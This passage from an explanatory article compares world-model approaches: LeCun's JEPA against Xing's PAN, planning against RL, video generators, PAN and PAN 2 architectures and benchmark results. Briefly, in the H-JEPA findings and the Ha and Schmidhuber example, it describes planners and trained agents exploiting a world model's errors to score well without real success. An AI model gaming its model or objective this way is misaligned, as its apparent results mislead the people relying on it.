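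Xing's basic point holds without the theorem. An encoder can drop information, and a latent loss will not penalise errors in what it has dropped. Whether that is bad depends on the information. LeCun's example is leaves, but the encoder might also drop the colour of a traffic light, which is hard to predict from the previous frame and extremely important. Reconstruction offers limited protection, because the leaves cover far more pixels than the light and can dominate the error.

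In practice, Xing's group also discards some detail. PAN's decoder works from a deliberately noisy version of the previous clip, so that it relies on lasting features such as the layout of the scene. The two sides still disagree about how to determine what a model should keep. *Business World Model* (2026) takes a middle position, at least for simulating companies. It argues that such a model need not reconstruct its surroundings but cannot rely on latent states unconnected to observable facts. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that lower prediction error gives better control. If this is right, a latent model's score on either loss is a poor guide to how well an agent will act with it.

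LeCun and Xing debated reconstruction in person at a 2026 spring school at UM6P, a university in Benguerir, Morocco. The organisers posted the video on 1 May. French Tech Journal reported that 337 people attended the school in person and more than 200 followed the debate online. Its notice describes reconstruction in GLP as "a validation mechanism", a way to test whether the model has understood the signal. *Critiques* gives reconstruction a larger role, using it to drive the training. LeCun could accept the smaller role without changing JEPA, since engineers can train a decoder afterwards and use it only for inspection.

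### Use: planning or reinforcement learning

Xing and colleagues object that MPC is slow, looks only a short way ahead and usually starts from simple random guesses about what to do. They prefer to train a policy with RL inside the world model, so the agent can act quickly and consider long-term rewards. They also suggest that the agent could simulate many situations in advance and store the resulting plans for later.

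LeCun objects that RL needs too many trials. Simulated trials use few resources and do no harm, so Xing's proposal largely meets that objection if the world model is accurate.

The two sides are closer here than the paper suggests. LeCun's 2022 design includes a critic that estimates costs beyond the planning horizon and a fast policy that learns to imitate the planner's decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* describes TD-MPC, an existing method that combines model predictive control (MPC) with learned estimates of long-term value. Xing's simulative reasoning searches over sequences of actions, so it is also a form of MPC.

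Recent JEPA results support some of Xing's complaints. H-JEPA plans by starting from random actions and improving them in up to 90 small steps, each of which lowers the predicted distance to the goal. Liu and colleagues ran it three times on the same 50 maze tasks. It solved 72% on average but solved 92% at least once, so the outcome depended heavily on the random start. Using five times as many initial guesses at the lowest level did not help, and the average was 70%.

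They then compared predicted and real results at 720 points in the maze. The first 10 steps of improvement reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The planner was finding actions that looked good only because the world model mispredicted their results.

In another test, the world model had to rank eight candidate plans at each of 300 points. Liu and colleagues carried out every plan in the simulator to see which was best.

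| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real error | How often the model picked the best plan | Real error of the plan it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's rankings were useless on plans the search had already optimised, but they were informative on the other two kinds. The recorded actions had a high error because they came from similar positions but were not chosen for the current goal.

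Liu and colleagues used these findings to build CriticJEPA, a planner that uses learned proposals at every level of the hierarchy. They trained the proposer on recorded stretches of movement, treating where the robot ended up as its goal. The planner then uses the unchanged world model to choose among the proposals. Choosing from 100 proposals gave a real error of 20.2, lower than H-JEPA's search reached at any stage, and the full planner solved more tasks with much less computation.

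Xing was right that simple random proposals hold MPC back, but Liu and colleagues fixed the problem without rewards or RL. Their findings also raise a concern about Xing's alternative, because a policy trained inside a world model can exploit the model's errors just as a planner can. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in 2018, when a player trained inside their model of a shooting game learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing. The trick failed in the real game.

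## Video generators, and what MBZUAI's own models have shown

LeCun wants a world model to leave out most of what a camera records. Developers of video generators try to predict all of it, and many regard this as world modelling too.

### The case for video

There is an enormous amount of video, and it shows what happens when things fall, pour and collide. To continue a clip of a cup sliding off a table, a generator has to put the cup in a plausible place in every frame. A generator that does this well for cups, waves and crowds has presumably learned something about how they behave. OpenAI called such models "world simulators" in the title of a 2024 report on Sora, its video generator. Generated video is also much easier to check than a list of latent numbers, because anyone can see whether the cup fell properly.

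Zhu Jun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the founder of the video company Shengshu, treats video generation as the foundation for the rest of his plan. *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), lists the plan's five levels: generating a world, interacting with it, acting in it, working in it as an autonomous agent, and organising it. Zhu expects the later levels to come more easily once the first works, much as people form a basic picture of the world before they refine a skill. In November 2026 Shengshu released Motubrain 2.0, which lets a robot watch a video of a person doing a task and then try the same steps without retraining. If robots can do this reliably, it is good evidence for Zhu's approach.

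### Xing's objection

Xing and colleagues answer that a world model's purpose is to give an agent a sandbox for thought experiments, and that it is "not fundamentally about generating videos". A driver deciding whether to brake or swerve needs two predictions from the same moment, one for each action. Sora and Google's Veo turn a prompt into one finished clip, so the driver cannot intervene partway through. In an example from MBZUAI (2025), most generators can show a drone flying over a city at sunset, but they fail when the user asks the drone to turn left at the river.

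A realistic clip can still be wrong. It may show a car swerving and stopping on a road too icy for it to stop.

Video generators can be used to compare actions, however, so the objection goes too far. Many accept a starting image along with the prompt, so a user can supply the same image twice, once with "brake" and once with "swerve", and get two futures. MBZUAI's own researchers test video generators this way, and one of the generators follows instructions slightly better than PAN does. The generators' bigger weakness is in sequences of several actions, where each new clip has to continue from the last one.

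Xing and colleagues also reviewed more specialised systems as they stood in July 2025. The game models Genie 2, Muse and Oasis could produce one or two minutes of play, though a real session may last hours. Genie 2 and Muse accepted only console-style inputs, and Oasis could show only worlds like Minecraft. The 3D scenes from the startup World Labs appeared to be static, with no physics and nobody else in them. Wayve's GAIA-2 and Nvidia's Cosmos simulated driving or robotics impressively but did not extend to social or more varied settings.

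Some of these criticisms are now out of date. Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026, so the limits of Genie 2 are a poor guide to current game models. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that works with text, images, video and 3D, and that can turn real scenes into simulations for robotics. It also models how scenes change over time, which answers the complaint about static scenes. Much of the control it offers is over the camera, though, and camera movement is easier to simulate than actions that change the scene, such as cooking. Xing's group has softened its own position too. The 2026 revision of *PAN* credits specialised models with strong results in their own fields and says PAN gives up some precision for breadth.

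### The mountaineering expedition

Xing and colleagues thought most test tasks were too small. They pointed out that a model that can simulate kitchen tools could not plan a restaurant's whole dinner service. They designed PAN around the example of a mountaineering expedition, which lasts for days and involves choosing equipment, reading the weather, tying ropes and working with teammates.

The proposed PAN would take in sight, sound, temperature, movement and possibly pain. Its tokens would include ordinary words and codes that the model learns, and it could add or merge tokens as it went along. If the climber considered buckling a carabiner to a harness, GLP's language level might predict "I am safely anchored", while its sensory level might predict the feel of the rope tightening. The learned switch would select which levels to use. The decoder would then reconstruct the full experience,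 including sound and temperature.

When the weather worsened, the agent could look up a plan from its stored simulations instead of working one out on the spot. This would save time in familiar situations, but the agent would still have to run new simulations in unfamiliar ones, where a climber most needs to think ahead.

### How the 2025 model works

The version of PAN that the institute reported in November 2025 is much simpler. It takes an image and an action described in words and predicts a short video clip.

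1. A vision encoder turns the image into a latent state. The encoder comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text.
2. Qwen's language model receives this state, the action and a history of earlier states and actions, arranged like a conversation. It produces 256 vectors, which are the predicted next latent state.
3. A video diffusion decoder turns the predicted state into a clip. The team adapted it from Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. The decoder also receives the text of the action and the end of the previous clip.
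4. The encoder processes the new clip, PAN adds the result to its history, and the user or agent chooses another action.

Because the decoder reads the action for itself, it could follow an instruction even if the predicted state were no help.

The simplest way to join the clips is to start each one from the last frame of the one before. But a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so motion can jump at the join, and any flaw in that frame carries over. PAN instead uses Causal Swin-DPM (short for "shift-window denoising process model"), which works on two clips at once.

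Suppose removing all the noise from a clip takes 1,000 steps. The earlier clip starts half finished, with 500 steps to go, and the later clip starts as pure noise. After 500 steps, the earlier clip is complete and leaves the window. The later clip is now half finished, and a new clip of pure noise joins behind it. The model therefore denoises each clip alongside the one before it. "Causal" means the later clip can use information from the earlier one but not the other way around, since the user may not have chosen the later action yet.

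### What the 2025 model learned from

The team cut videos from two public YouTube collections into clips and discarded 83.9% of them, including those with little movement, heavy editing or a person just talking to the camera. That left 8 million clips totalling about 4,500 hours, or roughly two seconds each. A vision-language model wrote a detailed caption of what changed in each clip, and PAN learned to treat the caption as the action.

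Treating a description of what changed as an action is a weak point, because the description often includes the outcome. In one demonstration in *PAN*, the "action" is that flames and lava surround a car, which no driver can choose to do. An agent deciding whether to nudge a glass needs to predict whether the glass will break. A model that has mostly seen captions like "the glass falls and breaks" has learned to illustrate an outcome it is given rather than predict it.

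The language model, which is supposed to predict how the world changes, also learned very little from the videos. The team first adapted the decoder on 960 Nvidia H200 processors, then froze the language model for joint training. In that stage, the team trained only the decoder and 256 query vectors, which prompt the language model for its prediction. PAN's knowledge of how events unfold therefore comes mainly from Qwen's earlier training and from the decoder.

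### How the 2025 model scored

Most of the evidence comes from one set of tests, described in *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026). *PAN* reports almost the same results. MBZUAI's PAN Team, including Xing, wrote *World Reasoning Arena*, so the institute designed the tests, ran them and entered its own model. It has released the code, so others can repeat the work.

GPT-4o wrote the instructions for the action tests, and a vision-language model judges how well each video follows them. Some instructions direct a person or vehicle, while others change the scene, for example by making it rain. The long-horizon tests measure how smoothly clips join and how well the videos maintain their content and style over a series of actions. The tests compared PAN with the commercial generators MiniMax, Kling and Gen-3, the open generators Wan 2.1 and 2.2, and two versions of Cosmos.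 All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Directing an agent | Changing the scene | Smoothness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 70.3 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 64.1 |
| MiniMax | 72.3 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 57.2 |
| Kling | 51.0 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 59.2 |
| Gen-3 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 17.3 | 59.2 |
| Cosmos 1 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 54.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 65.0 | 39.3 | 20.5 | 37.6 |
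| Wan 2.1 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 11.1 | 35.8 |

MiniMax followed actions best, although it is a video generator of the kind Xing criticises. PAN's advantage is in longer simulations. Over nine actions, PAN's consistency fell from 87.0 to 69.9, while that of Wan 2.1, the model behind PAN's decoder, fell from 90.8 to 29.1.

The smoothness score should be read with some caution because it doesn't test whether motion is physically possible. For frames near a join, it averages v × e^(−2.5a), where v is the speed of movement and a is the change in speed, both scaled from 0 to 1. Steady movement with v = 0.6 and a = 0.1 scores 0.47, while a jolt with the same v and a = 0.8 scores 0.08. At a join, a glass that slid smoothly through a solid table would therefore score well, and one that hit the floor and shattered might score badly.

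The planning tests are closer to what Xing wants from a world model. OpenAI's o3 proposes actions for a robot, the world model simulates each one, and o3 picks the action whose result looks closest to the goal. Human judges, who did not know which model they were rating, decided whether each attempt succeeded. With PAN, o3 completed four more of 15 household tasks than it did alone, and 11 more of 47 tasks that involved arranging blocks on a table. With Meta's V-JEPA 2, it completed one fewer household task than it did alone and five more block tasks. With Cosmos 2, it completed the same number of household tasks as it did alone and two more block tasks.

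This is the best evidence for PAN. SimuRA's tests could not separate the value of simulation from the value of having more options to choose from. Here, the other world models gave o3 the same chance to compare options but helped it much less. However, the samples are small, and the tasks began from recorded images, so the judges rated plans rather than a robot's actions.

A simpler test of single robot actions is less convincing. PAN scored 56.1%, Cosmos 2 31.1%, V-JEPA 2 15.5% and Cosmos 1 7.8%, but the scores are not strictly comparable. Human judges rated the predictions of the models that produce images. For V-JEPA 2, the team measured which of four possible next images was closest to its prediction, so guessing would have scored 25%. V-JEPA 2 may have scored below chance because the three wrong images were deliberately misleading. The team had also added a text encoder to the model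 and retrained it to accept instructions, which may not have worked well.

### Where the improvement came from

PAN differs from competing models in data, size and training, so comparing it with them cannot show whether GLP is responsible for its scores. A comparison in the 2026 revision of *PAN* tests this more directly. It starts with Wan 2.1, then adds PAN's data and its method for joining clips, and finally adds the language model that predicts the latent state.

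| Test | Wan 2.1 | PAN without the language model | Full PAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing an agent | 53.7 | 66.0 | 70.3 |
| Changing the scene | 36.0 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Smoothness | 11.0 | 44.6 | 53.6 |
| Consistency | 36.2 | 60.9 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came before the team added the language model. The new data and the joining method account for 33.6 of the 42.6 points gained in smoothness and 24.7 of the 27.9 points gained in consistency. The predicted latent state seems to help with directing agents and joining clips but made no real difference to scene changes. These smaller gains are uncertain because the full model also had an extra round of training.

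The comparison does not cover the planning tests, so it cannot show whether the latent state helps an agent plan. It also does not settle the argument with LeCun, because that would require comparing two models of the same size trained on the same data, one to predict latent states and the other to reconstruct observations.

*PAN* reports that the model still has problems. Objects sometimes pass through surfaces, the model handles small items and crowded scenes poorly, and verbal instructions are too imprecise to control a robot's force and timing. The paper suggests training a world model from scratch instead of adapting a generator that others built to make attractive videos.

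### PAN Arcadia and PAN 2

Jason Hiner of the newsletter The Deep View described PAN Arcadia, the real-time preview from April 2026, as a shift from passive simulation to active environments. MBZUAI sponsored the newsletter's launch issue on PAN, so the newsletter's praise is weak evidence. Arcadia addresses the complaint that users cannot intervene in a video. But steering with a keyboard is closer to the console-style input that Xing and colleagues criticised in Genie 2 than to the open-ended actions they want.

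PAN 2 is a bigger change. Its language model first writes a structured description of timed events. A 29-billion-parameter diffusion model then turns the description into a video of up to 20 seconds. Le Fil IA's *L'IFM de MBZUAI publie PAN 2, un modèle de monde ouvert* (2026), an AI-written news summary, adds that the institute trained the diffusion model from scratch on hundreds of millions of videos. The default language model is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institute released the weights and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

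The written description lets a person read the prediction and compare it with what happens. It also means an outside company's language model does much of the predicting. This fits Xing's view that language models belong inside a world model, and it gives some support to the idea that language models already are world models.

Xing reports that PAN 2 scored 84.5% on a test of six aspects of physical understanding, including whether objects behave consistently and whether a scene stays the same from another viewpoint. In simulations of multi-step plans, it completed 75.1% of the steps but 34.0% of the full plans. Le Fil IA says there were 100 plans and that PAN 2 did best of the six models tested. It also reports that PAN 2 trailed the video generator MiniMax-H3 on single actions and in human preference, and scored 37.48 against 42.91 on Physics-IQ, a test of physical realism.

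Plans succeed less often than single steps because errors accumulate, as LeCun warned. If every plan had four steps and each step succeeded independently 75.1% of the time, about 32% of plans would succeed. At 90% per step, about 66% would. Xing draws the hopeful conclusion that modest gains in reliability will bring large gains in planning. By the same arithmetic, planning an expedition with hundreds of steps seems very far off, unless the agent can check the real world and correct its plan along the way.

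Removing either the language model or the diffusion model's visual prediction reduced the share of completed plans to zero, a much larger effect than in the 2025 model. This shows that PAN 2 relies on both parts. It is weaker evidence that the design is better than others, because a diffusion model trained on detailed descriptions may perform badly without them. A comparison with another generator given the same descriptions would be fairer. PAN 2 also had far more training data than PAN, and its video model has about twice as many parameters, so its progress cannot be credited to the architecture alone.

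### The proposal and the released models

| Proposal | PAN, 2025 | PAN 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many senses, including sound, temperature and pain | Images, video and text | Images, video and text |
| Both tokens and continuous numbers | Continuous vectors for the predicted state | A written description and a continuous visual state |
| A learned switch between levels | One fixed sequence | Language model first, then diffusion model |
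| Expeditions lasting days | Tests of up to nine actions | Clips of up to 20 seconds and multi-step plans |
| Agents that learn inside the model | An existing agent uses PAN to plan | Agents learn from simulated interaction |

PAN 2 comes closer to the proposed mixture of words and sensory detail, but still lacks the learned switch and the wider range of senses. Progress on learning agents is harder to judge. In the summary of a 2025 talk on *PAN*, Xing described training with both self-supervised learning (learning by predicting its own data) and RL, but the technical report describes training only on video prediction, without rewards. Xing now reports that PAN 2 supports agents that learn from simulated interaction. The important test is whether those agents also do better outside the simulation, because Ha and Schmidhuber's player easily learned to exploit the errors in its model.
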